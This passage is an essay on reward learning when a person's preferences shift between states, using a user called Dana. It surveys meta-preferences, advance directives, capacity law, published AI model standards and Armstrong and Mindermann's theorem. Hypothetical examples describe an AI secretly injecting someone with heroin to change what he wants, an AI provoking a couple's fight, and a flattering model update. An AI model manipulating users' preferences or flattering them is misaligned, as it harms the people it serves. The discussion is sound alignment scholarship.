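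Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, the developers should reconsider whether to build the system. That is sensible for a recommender that might turn people into conspiracy theorists, but less convincing for an assistant that someone consults in a crisis, because refusing to answer also has consequences. The result also depends on what counts as inaction. For a chat assistant, it might be silence, a refusal or a neutral list of options, and a person could score these very differently. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

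### When the system causes the state

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person will choose more heroin if injected and a feast if not. Armstrong scores these outcomes on pleasure and on enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people commonly endorse as genuine. Heroin scores higher on pleasure (1 versus 1/3), but the feast scores higher on enjoyment (1/2 versus 0).

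At least three accounts fit the man's behaviour:

- His reward changes from enjoyment to pleasure when the AI injects him, and he pursues it rationally in both cases.
- His reward changes in the same way, but the injection also forces him to take heroin, which happens to be what he now wants.
- He wants enjoyment throughout, and the injection forces him to act against it.

On the first two accounts, the AI does better by injecting him, because 1 is more than 1/2. On the third, it does better by leaving him alone, because 1/2 is more than 0. His choices alone can't show which account is right.

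Armstrong measures how far an AI has overridden someone's reward by the shortfall between how well he does by that reward and the best he could do. On the third account, the shortfall after an injection is 1/2, because he could have had the feast. On the first account it is zero, although the AI has rewritten what he wants. Armstrong says his model can represent an override but can't establish that one has happened. The measure also counts ordinary mistakes, since there is a shortfall when an AI lets someone pursue his goals badly.

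The DR-MDP gives another reason to reject the injection. Without the AI, the man would not have entered the drugged state. The natural shifts reward objective therefore gives no weight to what he wants in that state, and under the constrained real-time reward objective the AI may not put him there. Keeping track of states is an advantage here, because a pooled reward does not record how a person came to make a judgement.

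But we can't always decide how much authority a state should have by looking at what caused it. A therapist or teacher may change what people want for the better, and someone can reach a terrible state without an AI's influence. If Dana drinks for reasons unrelated to the assistant, her drinking is part of her natural course, so the natural shifts and constrained objectives would give her late judgements their usual authority.

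*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in someone's moral preferences, which alignment should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. For example, later decisions may deserve more weight if they reflect fuller deliberation. The paper suggests reweighting the data for legitimate changes and using methods that tolerate noise when preferences vary at random. Both methods depend on knowing why the preferences changed, and neither fits Dana well because she moves back and forth between states. Giving recent ratings more weight would favour whichever state she was in last, and neither of her answers is rare enough to dismiss as noise.

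In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as the problem of controlling how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict at the same moment. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation, good for the person's agency and open to the person's endorsement on reflection. This allows helpful influence, and Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes already shape preferences deliberately.

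Their conditions still need an order of priority. Bob the conspiracy theorist might have a coherent outlook that he endorses whenever he thinks about it, even though the evidence contradicts it. Someone would have to decide that evidence matters more. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. If the developers ask Dana which of her states should decide, the way they ask could affect her answer.

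### Applying the rules to Dana

Suppose again that reply A scores −1 when Dana is sober and +2 after she drinks, and that reply B scores 0 in both states. Inaction also scores 0 in both. Dana gives 60% of her ratings when sober, and for simplicity the table also uses 60% as the share of time she is sober.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her present state | A: −1 when sober, +2 after drinking | B when sober, A after drinking |
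| Follow the state she is in more often | 60% sober, 40% after drinking | B |
| Average the strength of her preferences | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2 | A |
| Act only if no state prefers inaction | Sober score for A is below 0 | Not A |

Under the first rule, which seems to let each Dana govern her own evenings, the late Dana can decide for the sober Dana too, because resigning is hard to undo. If the late Dana had a one in ten chance of acting on reply A in each conversation, there would be an 88% chance that she resigned within 20 conversations.

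Deciding by how much time she spends in each state avoids this, but it ignores how strong her preferences are in each one. If A scored +20 after drinking, the rule would still choose B. It could also give the wrong answer if she drank on most evenings during a bad month, because the late state would then be the more common one.

Averaging accounts for how strong her preferences are, but it assumes that a point of reward means the same in both states. This can't be checked from her ratings alone, because they don't separate beta from the scale of her rewards. If drinking makes her more decisive and raises her beta from 1 to 2, her late ratings imply a difference of +1, not +2. The average is then 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, which favours B. If her sober beta stays at 1, any late beta above about 1.33 reverses the result.

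Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem with letting Bob report how much he cares in each state. If natural Bob knew that the system would add up the scores, he could exaggerate his objection until it outweighed everything the conspiracy theorist would gain. The conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in return, and the escalation would never end. Dana might do the same if she learned how the developers were using her ratings.

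The cautious rule rejects A but doesn't choose between B and inaction, because both score 0. This is a good result if Dana has only three weeks' savings. But if she has wanted to leave for two years and can afford to, the rule will keep rejecting A for as long as she is afraid. Adding a better reply would help in either case. Suppose the assistant could also offer to draft a resignation letter with her and keep it until the morning, and she scored this at +0.5 when sober and +1 after drinking. This reply would pass the cautious rule and score higher than B by both judgements.

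### Combining preferences with meta-preferences

Dana may also have views about her own preferences, and these could help decide between her states. Armstrong's research agenda gives such meta-preferences a central role. Its starting material is "partial preferences", simple comparisons that exist within a person's mental model of a situation, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. The proposed method is roughly as follows:

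1. Find the person's partial preferences at a particular time, along with their strength. Where necessary, ask brief hypothetical questions that disturb her normal frame of mind as little as possible.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
4. Use her meta-preferences to raise or lower those weights, starting with the highest level.

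The result is a single utility function, which scores every possible outcome. Armstrong wants this because it would be more stable than a set of conflicting preferences. He expects the weighted sum to produce compromises where possible. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies might do charity work and play aggressive online games. A meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

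In Dana's case, the average before any adjustment is +0.2. If she has a meta-preference against making decisions about work after drinking, and it halves the weight of her late judgement, the weighted total becomes 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B. Any meta-preference that reduced the late weight by more than a quarter would also make the total favour B.

But after a few drinks, she might say that she doesn't want fear to run her life. If this meta-preference halves the sober weight instead, the total is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.5. If both meta-preferences apply equally, both weights halve and A wins, as it did with the original weights.

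*The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay about people whose parts want different things, makes this objection in general terms. Simple appeals to meta-preferences move the conflict up a level, where there may be many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences. The essay models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that combines the goals into actions. An AI could align itself with any of these:

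- It could follow the output of the combining process. If someone asks for help to be more productive, the AI might then make him stop caring about his friends and family, because he did ask to be productive.
- It could serve the parts directly. If someone asks for a holiday destination to visit with her partner, the AI might infer that she secretly wants to leave him and book somewhere horrible to cause a fight.
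- It could learn to represent the whole person and then extend everything it has learned. The result may depend more on which parts are easy to represent than on what she originally wanted.

*The self-unalignment problem* also discusses Andrew Critch's theorem about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. Under an efficient policy, the machine comes to prioritize whichever party's beliefs best predict what it observes. If sober Dana is better at predicting how long a job search takes, her priorities would gain weight over time. The essay calls this "somewhat cruel", since a part could lose influence just because it understands the world less well. Sober Dana could also be right about the job market and still misjudge how much freedom is worth.

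*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* doubts that people can reliably say how an AI should combine their preferences. What they say about this would often be disastrous if an AI acted on it, so the author trusts the result less with each added level of such reasoning. The author would prefer an AI that builds an explicit model of the person to keep its conclusions consistent, and suspects that large models with plenty of computing power will do better than a process with many hand-designed steps.

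That may improve the AI's predictions of what Dana would say about her preferences, but the developers still have to decide which of those statements to follow. Armstrong's method also builds its utility function from her preferences around a particular time. If the developers choose a sober Tuesday morning, they have already favored her sober state.

### Letting one state bind another

Dana could instead make a rule in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him more tightly if he begs for release. In a more ordinary example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her fast food.

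Psychiatry has a similar practice, the psychiatric advance directive, in which someone with a recurring illness such as bipolar disorder writes down, while well, which treatment she wants in a crisis. In the self-binding version, often called a Ulysses contract, she also asks her doctors to treat her even if she refuses at the time. The best argument for this is that she may have been through several episodes and seen what followed. She is deciding about her own life from experience, so the doctors who carry out her instructions aren't simply imposing their values.

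Dementia is a harder case because the person may never return to the state in which she wrote her directive. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman with dementia who seems happy but had earlier written a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed it. He distinguished her interest in pleasant experiences from her critical interests, meaning her convictions about what makes her life as a whole go well. He argued that the directive should prevail because she wrote it when she could still form and act on such convictions.

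The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to the woman as she is now. People who write directives may misjudge what life with dementia will be like, and they can't revise their decision once they have experienced it. The patient may no longer understand the convictions behind her directive, but she can still enjoy her life. Dresser also questioned whether the earlier person has authority over someone the illness has changed so much.

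Dworkin's answer resembles initial reward and risks lock-in. Bob the conspiracy theorist could also write a directive telling the system to ignore him if he ever changed his mind. A judgement can't have authority merely because it came first. Dworkin also favours the earlier judgement because the person who made it was able to form convictions about her life as a whole, but the scores in a DR-MDP don't measure that ability.

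Self-binding is easier to defend for Dana than for someone with dementia, because she will be sober again tomorrow and can then see how her instruction worked and change it. Suppose she tells the assistant one morning that if she asks about resigning late at night, it should help her write down her reasons and return to them the next day. This delays the decision by a few hours, but she can still resign. An instruction never to help her resign would be much harder to justify, especially if she wrote it out of fear.

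Her late self could also tell the assistant to remind her in the morning that she has wanted to leave for two years, even if she then says she has changed her mind. If the developers let only the sober Dana give instructions, they would be giving her authority without admitting it. They could instead require her to confirm an instruction in both states before it takes effect, which applies the cautious rule to instructions instead of replies. This would probably permit the overnight delay, since she might accept that in either state.

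She could still change her mind at midnight and tell the assistant to ignore the delay. The assistant would then have to decide whether she was fit to cancel her own instruction, which it could not determine from either of her reward functions.

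## Judging by welfare, capacity and norms instead of preferences

Doctors face a similar problem when a confused or distressed patient refuses treatment. They ask whether she is able to make the decision, and they decide for her only if she isn't. They don't estimate how strongly she prefers each option.

The fifth view applies this approach to the learned reward. Its supporters think a person's preferences are the wrong target, however carefully developers correct them. In Dana's case, they think developers should ask how her life is likely to go, whether she is able to decide about her job tonight, and what an adviser in the assistant's position owes her. Her ratings help answer these questions, but they don't define the right answers.

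### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, in which an AI system is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many people.

Their central claim is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Suppose two people both want to resign, one because her boss is unfair and the other because the work bores her. They would give the same ratings, and a reward model would learn the same number for both. If the boss then left, only the bored person would still have her reason to resign, but an assistant that had learned just the number could not tell which person that was.

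Scoring options with a single number also implies that any two can be compared. Dana's pooled ratings gave her replies almost equal scores, which looks like indifference between staying and leaving. If she were indifferent, a tiny pay rise would make her prefer to stay. But someone torn between security and independence would probably still be torn after the pay rise. No reward function can represent this, because if staying and leaving score the same, staying with a pay rise must score higher than leaving.

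Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. After years in a dull job, Dana might stop wanting anything better. More information won't necessarily bring the wish back, so adaptation is a problem for deferring to what she would want on reflection as well as for taking her ratings as given. Someone who judges by welfare can say that her life is going badly even though she is content with it, but then has to defend an account of what makes a life go well.

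Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning still works well enough for limited tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. They also argue that RLHF already aims at something other than preferences. Raters typically judge how well an answer follows instructions, or how harmless it is, and can do this without liking the answer. On this reading, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and developers should ask whether it is the right standard for the assistant's role.

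For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who:

- doesn't assume that what someone wants in one situation carries over to another
- helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best
- respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and leaves room for them to change without manipulating them
- respects other people too, for instance by trying to dissuade someone who wants to hurt somebody out of anger

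A defender of preferences could accept much of this by counting values among a person's preferences and allowing that some options can't be compared. The two sides disagree most clearly when a user wants to harm someone else, because even her most considered preferences might favour doing so. They are closer on a decision about Dana's own life, since a good assistant still has to learn what she cares about.

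The norms also need a source of authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its norms, which can differ by role. A career coach and a chatbot run by Dana's employer would have different obligations to her. Agreement doesn't have to mean a majority vote. In one of their examples, copyright holders could veto an assistant that generates copyrighted stories, even though most users would enjoy it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't give a definitive list of norms, and at present the companies that build the assistants write most of them.

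### When a person's word governs

In medicine and law, a person's word governs a decision about her own life if she has decision-making capacity. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that clinicians commonly assess. Applied to Dana, they are:

- Understanding: she can take in the relevant facts, such as that resigning will end her salary.
- Appreciation: she recognises that those facts apply to her. She may lack this if she agrees that job searches take months but insists, for no reason, that hers will take a day.
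- Reasoning: she can use the facts to compare her options in light of what matters to her.
- Expressing a choice: she can communicate a decision and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, uses a similar test. People must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows that she probably lacks it because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, which can be temporary. Before concluding that she can't decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her, such as explaining the choice more simply or waiting until she is more alert.

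Capacity is specific to a decision, so a person may be able to choose her dinner but not to sell her house. A psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. In Re C, a 1994 English case, a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. He had delusions about a great career in medicine, but the High Court upheld his refusal because he understood and believed what the doctors had told him about his leg and could weigh that information.

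Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. If it were, people would be free to decide only when the assessor agreed with them. An unwise choice can still be a reason to check, especially if it is out of character, but the check has to look at how the person is deciding. Any bias detector that scores the chosen answer could therefore make the mistake of treating Dana's wish to resign as evidence of an error.

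Some ethicists want a stricter test of decision-making capacity when a mistake would do more harm, so that refusing a life-saving operation requires more ability than refusing a plaster. Critics reply that varying the standard lets assessors' own views of the right decision influence their assessment. A compromise is to keep the same standard but check more carefully that the person meets it when the stakes are high.

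### Drink, depression, mania and addiction

A few glasses of wine do not by themselves remove Dana's capacity. She may be less cautious than usual and still know what she has in the bank, what her rent is and why she wants to leave her job. If she is too drunk to keep these facts in mind, she lacks capacity for this decision, but only for a few hours. Anyone deciding for her under the Act would have to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. Since resigning can almost always wait until morning, there would rarely be a reason to decide for her.

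Depression more often affects appreciation and reasoning than understanding. A depressed person may know that most people recover with treatment but be unable to believe that she could. Or she may be so hopeless that she gives no weight to what happens to her. But many people with depression can make important decisions. A pessimistic view of a bad job may also be accurate.

A person with mania can be quick, fluent and certain. He may know that most new restaurants fail but find it unthinkable that his own could, which suggests a failure of appreciation. He might choose the riskier plan every time someone asks, which would give him a high rationality parameter even if he lacked capacity.

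Addiction is the most disputed of these cases. Someone who smokes while wishing to quit usually understands the risks and can reason about them, so under the ordinary test of capacity the decision is still his. But severe craving or withdrawal may leave a person unable to weigh anything except the drug. The philosopher Louis Charland argued that people addicted to heroin generally can't give valid consent to a trial that offers them heroin, but other bioethicists have replied that he underestimates their control. The capacity test is also little help in deciding between what the smoker wants and what he wishes he wanted.

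The capacity test is similarly limited for Dana. On most evenings she probably has capacity both at breakfast and at midnight, in which case neither answer overrides the other. The test would exclude some of her late judgements, but probably fewer than someone who sees drunkenness as an obvious defect might expect. The developers could still use an excluded rating as evidence, for example of how unhappy she is at work.

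### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

An assistant can't assess a user as a doctor would, but its developers can decide in advance how it should behave toward her. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to several things besides a user's immediate desires, including her deeper goals, her wellbeing, and her right to make decisions about her own life. Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic or dishonest. For example, if a user says that her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to mention it.

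The constitution also accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places more emphasis on instructions. OpenAI sets a few hard rules, mostly to prevent serious harm, that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. It doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity as their own goal, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

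Long-term interests still matter to OpenAI, which commits to optimising replies "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". When it announced an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model didn't cause significant harm "to the user or others".

Both companies treat a crisis differently from an unwise wish. Anthropic lets Claude end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Claude may not do so if the person shows signs of crisis and might hurt themselves or someone else. Under the constitution, Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business running the assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance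 on self-harm to possible signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing false or dangerous beliefs.

If Dana asked for a resignation letter, both standards would probably favour writing it. Claude might also ask about her savings. If the assistant could send the letter itself, OpenAI's guidance on side effects would matter more, because under it, models should minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible approaches.

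### How a written standard enters training

A published standard affects the learned reward only if the developers use it in training. Anthropic's method is called constitutional AI. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so training no longer relies solely on human feedback. In the version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, this happened in two stages:

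1. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to produce the rewritten answers.
2. The model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

The second stage replaced human ratings of harmlessness with the AI judge's choices and kept human ratings of helpfulness. It still used the ordinary formula for learning from comparisons, but the harmlessness comparisons were based on principles someone had written.

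One of OpenAI's methods is deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. OpenAI also tests its models against scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible. It acknowledges that the models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Ratings are one possible cause, as OpenAI found with a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

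The protection a standard gives depends on how the developers combine it with ratings. Suppose they subtract 2 points from any reply that urges a drastic step without asking about the user's situation. With Dana's pooled ratings, the difference between A and B falls from +0.05 to −1.95. With the same penalty as before for drifting from the starting model (lambda = 0.5), the trained assistant gives reply A about 2% of the time instead of 53%. But if all her ratings came after drinking, the difference would fall only from +2 to 0, and the assistant would still give A half the time. A fixed deduction can be too small to outweigh strong ratings, but a rule that excludes such replies would apply however she rated them.

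Written standards also need interpretation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that language models can reliably reason about difficult moral questions by imitating people or criticising their own answers. An AI judge could have learned from human text that sensible people keep their jobs, and so read a neutral-sounding principle about wellbeing as a reason to favour staying in a job. Developers can at least publish a principle for others to dispute, which is harder to do with a bias spread over thousands of ratings.

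### The paternalism objection

The obvious objection is that this is paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. Dana knows her job, her finances and her tolerance for risk far better than a developer does. Even if the developer is right about what would be best for her, treating her as unfit to run her own life is wrong in itself. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything.

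AI assistants make the objection more serious in some ways. A standard built into a popular assistant affects millions of people, not just one as when a friend misjudges Dana, and most of them will never know that it shaped the advice they received. Companies also have their own interests. They may be too cautious because they fear lawsuits, and could describe this caution as concern for users. Users may also be treated unequally, since someone who mentions bipolar disorder could get warnings when others would get help.

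Supporters can reply that declining to urge someone to resign isn't interference. Dana can write to her boss whenever she likes, and she has no right to encouragement from an adviser who thinks the plan is rash. This is a good defence of not giving reply A, but it doesn't justify hiding information from her, exaggerating the risks or pretending to be unable to draft a letter, because those would deceive her or limit what she can do.

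Another reply comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice that a person makes freely and with knowledge of the risks. Soft paternalism means interfering only if her choice isn't sufficiently voluntary, or only for long enough to find out whether it is. Mill accepted something similar. In his example, a bystander may hold back a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should usually warn him and let him choose, though Mill made an exception for someone in a state "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

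This exception might cover Dana on her worst evenings, but it could also cover anyone who is upset. A developer who wanted to control people's choices could describe those choices as not voluntary. The presumption of capacity guards against this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. Sugden's requirement that people acknowledge an error themselves is another safeguard, though someone may not be able to meet it during a manic episode.

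In *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, a study for a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, Horter and colleagues also found some evidence that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intention behind their words rather than the words themselves. In *DPhil the Future*, an Oxford series by doctoral students, Horter explains related work on how a robot can do this. If the robot detects a possible mistake, it uses a language model to work out what the person most likely meant, and can check with them. Asked to put the dishes in the dishwasher, it might first point out that some aren't dishwasher-safe.

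This supports correcting slips and checking before doing something the user would regret. The person with the dishes wants them intact and will probably be grateful for the reminder. It is weaker support for overriding Dana, because she means what she says at midnight and may have thought about her savings and decided that they don't matter. Asking is still reasonable in both cases, and it lets Dana correct the assistant's guess about her.

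### What a good adviser owes Dana tonight

On this view, the developers have to decide how a good adviser would treat someone who writes that she is fed up with her job and wants to leave tonight. They no longer have to choose between Dana's preference to wait and her preference to resign.

The adviser wouldn't know whether she was drunk. Suppose that 10% of such late messages come from people too drunk to weigh the decision, and that a detector based on typing errors catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 80 from people who lack capacity and 90 from people who have it. A flagged user would then have a 47% chance of lacking capacity, while English law requires incapacity to be more likely than not.

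The adviser can be careful without making that judgement. Let p be the probability that Dana can't weigh the decision, L the harm that a night's delay would then prevent, and c the cost of the delay if she can weigh it. Suggesting a delay is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

At p = 47%, L has to be only slightly larger than c for the suggestion to be worthwhile. At p = 5%, L has to be more than 19 times c. Losing her income with only three weeks' savings could easily be that much worse than waiting a night. For someone with two years of savings and a settled plan, L is much smaller. But the calculation counts only her welfare, so it can support a suggestion without giving the assistant any right to insist.

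A good first reply would take Dana's unhappiness seriously, ask how long she could manage without a salary and whether anything has to happen tonight, and offer to help with a letter. Both versions of Dana would get this reply, because the assistant can't tell them apart until they answer. If she has forgotten that she has only three weeks' savings, the assistant should remind her plainly. If she says she has wanted to leave for two years, has enough money and knows her notice period, the assistant should help her resign, even if she has been drinking.

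If she asked for an overnight delay one morning and now wants to cancel it, the adviser should ask what has changed. A clear answer that takes account of her earlier reasons is good evidence that she is fit to cancel it. If she can't remember the request or can't follow the question, the adviser should keep the delay and tell her so. If she says she can't go on, the adviser should stop discussing the job and find out whether she is safe.

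The delay also has to end. If Dana comes back on ten evenings and gives the same reasons each time, another suggestion to sleep on it amounts to a refusal. Her persistence is evidence that the wish is settled, although it could mean that she only discusses her job after drinking. The adviser could find out by raising the subject one morning.

To train an assistant to behave like this, the developers would show raters A and B, along with replies with questions about Dana's situation, and ask which reply a good adviser would give. Dana could still report whether a reply was clear, whether it showed an understanding of her problem and whether it was condescending. Her ratings on these points would carry particular weight because the assistant was advising her.

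This gives the developers a defensible answer for tonight, but a good adviser will eventually need to know what Dana wants from her working life. If she can afford to leave and still hesitates, the adviser has to consider whether fear is holding her back or she values security more than she admits after a few drinks. The adviser can use norms about respect and honesty to decide how to raise the question with her, but not to work out which explanation is right.

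## Whether behaviour can tell a bias from a preference

An adviser might watch Dana for many months to find out whether fear keeps her in her job or she simply values security. This would make her behaviour easier to predict, but it would not by itself show which parts of it are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this for any person and any amount of data in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The implications of their result determine how far developers can correct errors without making value judgements.

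### Three explanations of the same habit

Sam drinks wine every evening. His policy is the full list of what he would do in every situation he could face. A planner, as before, is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. With p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy, an explanation of Sam fits if:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the person's actual policy, so with this planner every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

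This planner may look like a trick, but explanations with more structure also disagree completely about what he wants:

| Explanation | Reward for drinking | Reward for not drinking | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to drink and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Drinks |
| He wants not to drink and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Drinks |
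| He wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Follows habit, whatever the reward | Drinks |

Testing Sam in a new situation would not show which explanation is right. Suppose a doctor offers him a pill that makes wine taste foul, and he refuses it. He could be a man who wants to drink, a perverse planner who would love to take the pill, or a man who refuses pills by habit. Each explanation can be extended to any new situation by assigning a reward of 1, −1 or 0, respectively, to whatever he does there. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Sam would do in every situation, so no further test could teach her anything.

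Uncertainty about the planner is more serious than other ambiguities in reward learning. Doubling every reward changes no choices, so not knowing the scale does no harm, and some other ambiguities can be resolved by watching a rational person in enough different environments. Uncertainty about the planner remains even then, and it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to order Sam's wine, and the right decision is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. If it always orders and he would rather it didn't, he is 2 points worse off than he could have been. If it tosses a coin, he is 1 point worse off on average, whichever he wants, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

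### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule doesn't necessarily eliminate the perverse Sam, because a strange explanation can still be short. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for Sam's policy has 1,000 lines (an invented number).

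1. Any explanation that fits already contains his policy, because a program can apply the planner to the reward function and read off the result. If that step takes 5 lines, no explanation can be shorter than 995 lines.
2. Anyone who has the 1,000 lines can build each explanation in the table by adding a few more. For the Sam who plans well, the extra lines give 1 to whatever the program predicts he will do and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest.
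3. All three explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible length.

A psychologist's account might include a liking for wine, a concern for his health and a weakness that sets in at nine in the evening. It has to reproduce the same policy and also specify which parts of that policy are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the explanations in the table, but they offer this only as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

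Even if the conjecture is wrong, preferring simpler accounts is not enough to identify what Sam wants. We could take the best possible account of him, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it chooses. The new account would predict the same behaviour and be only slightly longer, yet it would imply that his preferences are the opposite of those in the original.

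Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help either. Someone could invent a programming language in which the psychologist's account is a single symbol, but they would need to know the right account first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length leaves the explanations in the table about as good as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude those explanations, but it would allow mixtures, such as Sam drinking out of habit on weekdays and for pleasure at weekends.

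Choosing the simplest model of a person's behaviour may sometimes give the wrong answer. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a blog post about robots that learn a person's reward by working with them, considers a robot that forcibly injects someone with heroin. Afterwards, a model of that person as an opioid seeker may be much simpler than a model of an actual human being.

### What people add to the behaviour

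The theorem applies only to an observer with no prior view of what counts as a mistake. People, however, judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Because the theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, could be enough to tell biases from preferences.

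People agree more about what counts as a mistake in easy cases than in hard ones. If someone leaves a restaurant in another person's coat, nearly everybody will call it a mistake. For harder cases, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer.

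To measure agreement on the cases that matter to developers, researchers could show people from several cultures the same records, including Sam's, and ask which acts were errors. If drinkers and teetotallers gave the same answers, developers would have a standard that most users could accept. The standard could still be wrong, but developers would no longer be imposing their own opinion.

Sam's own words are another source of evidence. Suppose he drinks on 30 evenings and says on 25 of the following mornings that he wishes he hadn't. His regret is informative if we make the weak assumption that people usually mean what they say. We need some assumption because talking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too, and Sam could be saying the opposite of what he wants.

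Sam's regret shows that his evening choices and his morning judgements don't both express one stable preference. It doesn't show which of them is distorted, because craving could affect his choices and a hangover or shame could affect his judgements. An observer who calls the drinking a mistake is assuming that people's later judgements of their actions are more reliable than their choices. That assumption is often plausible, particularly if Sam still regrets the wine on mornings when he feels well.

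Weak assumptions go a long way with Sam. If his choices respond to what he wants, he isn't acting purely by habit, and if he usually pursues what he wants, he isn't perverse. But the explanation in which he simply wants to drink is not the only one left. Suppose the wine gives him 6 points of pleasure tonight, and consider two accounts of what it costs him tomorrow:

- The cost is 4 and he weighs it correctly, so drinking is worth 6 − 4 = 2.
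- The cost is 8, but he has a present bias that halves anything in the future, so drinking seems worth 6 − 4 = 2 when it is really worth −2.

Both accounts predict the same choice every evening, with the same reliability. An observer could tell them apart by asking Sam at breakfast whether to buy wine for that night. The unbiased Sam says yes, because the wine is still worth 2. The biased Sam says no, because the pleasure is now in the future too, so both amounts are halved, and 3 minus 4 is −1.

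If he says no, the observer can reject the unbiased account. But another account now fits both choices, in which the morning choice is the mistake. The cost might really be 4, and Sam might be so anxious about his health at breakfast that he counts it double, which makes the wine seem worth 6 − 8 = −2. Seeing more behaviour has let the observer rule out one explanation, but the observer must still decide which time of day shows Sam's real preference, just as Dana's developers must choose between her sober and late ratings.

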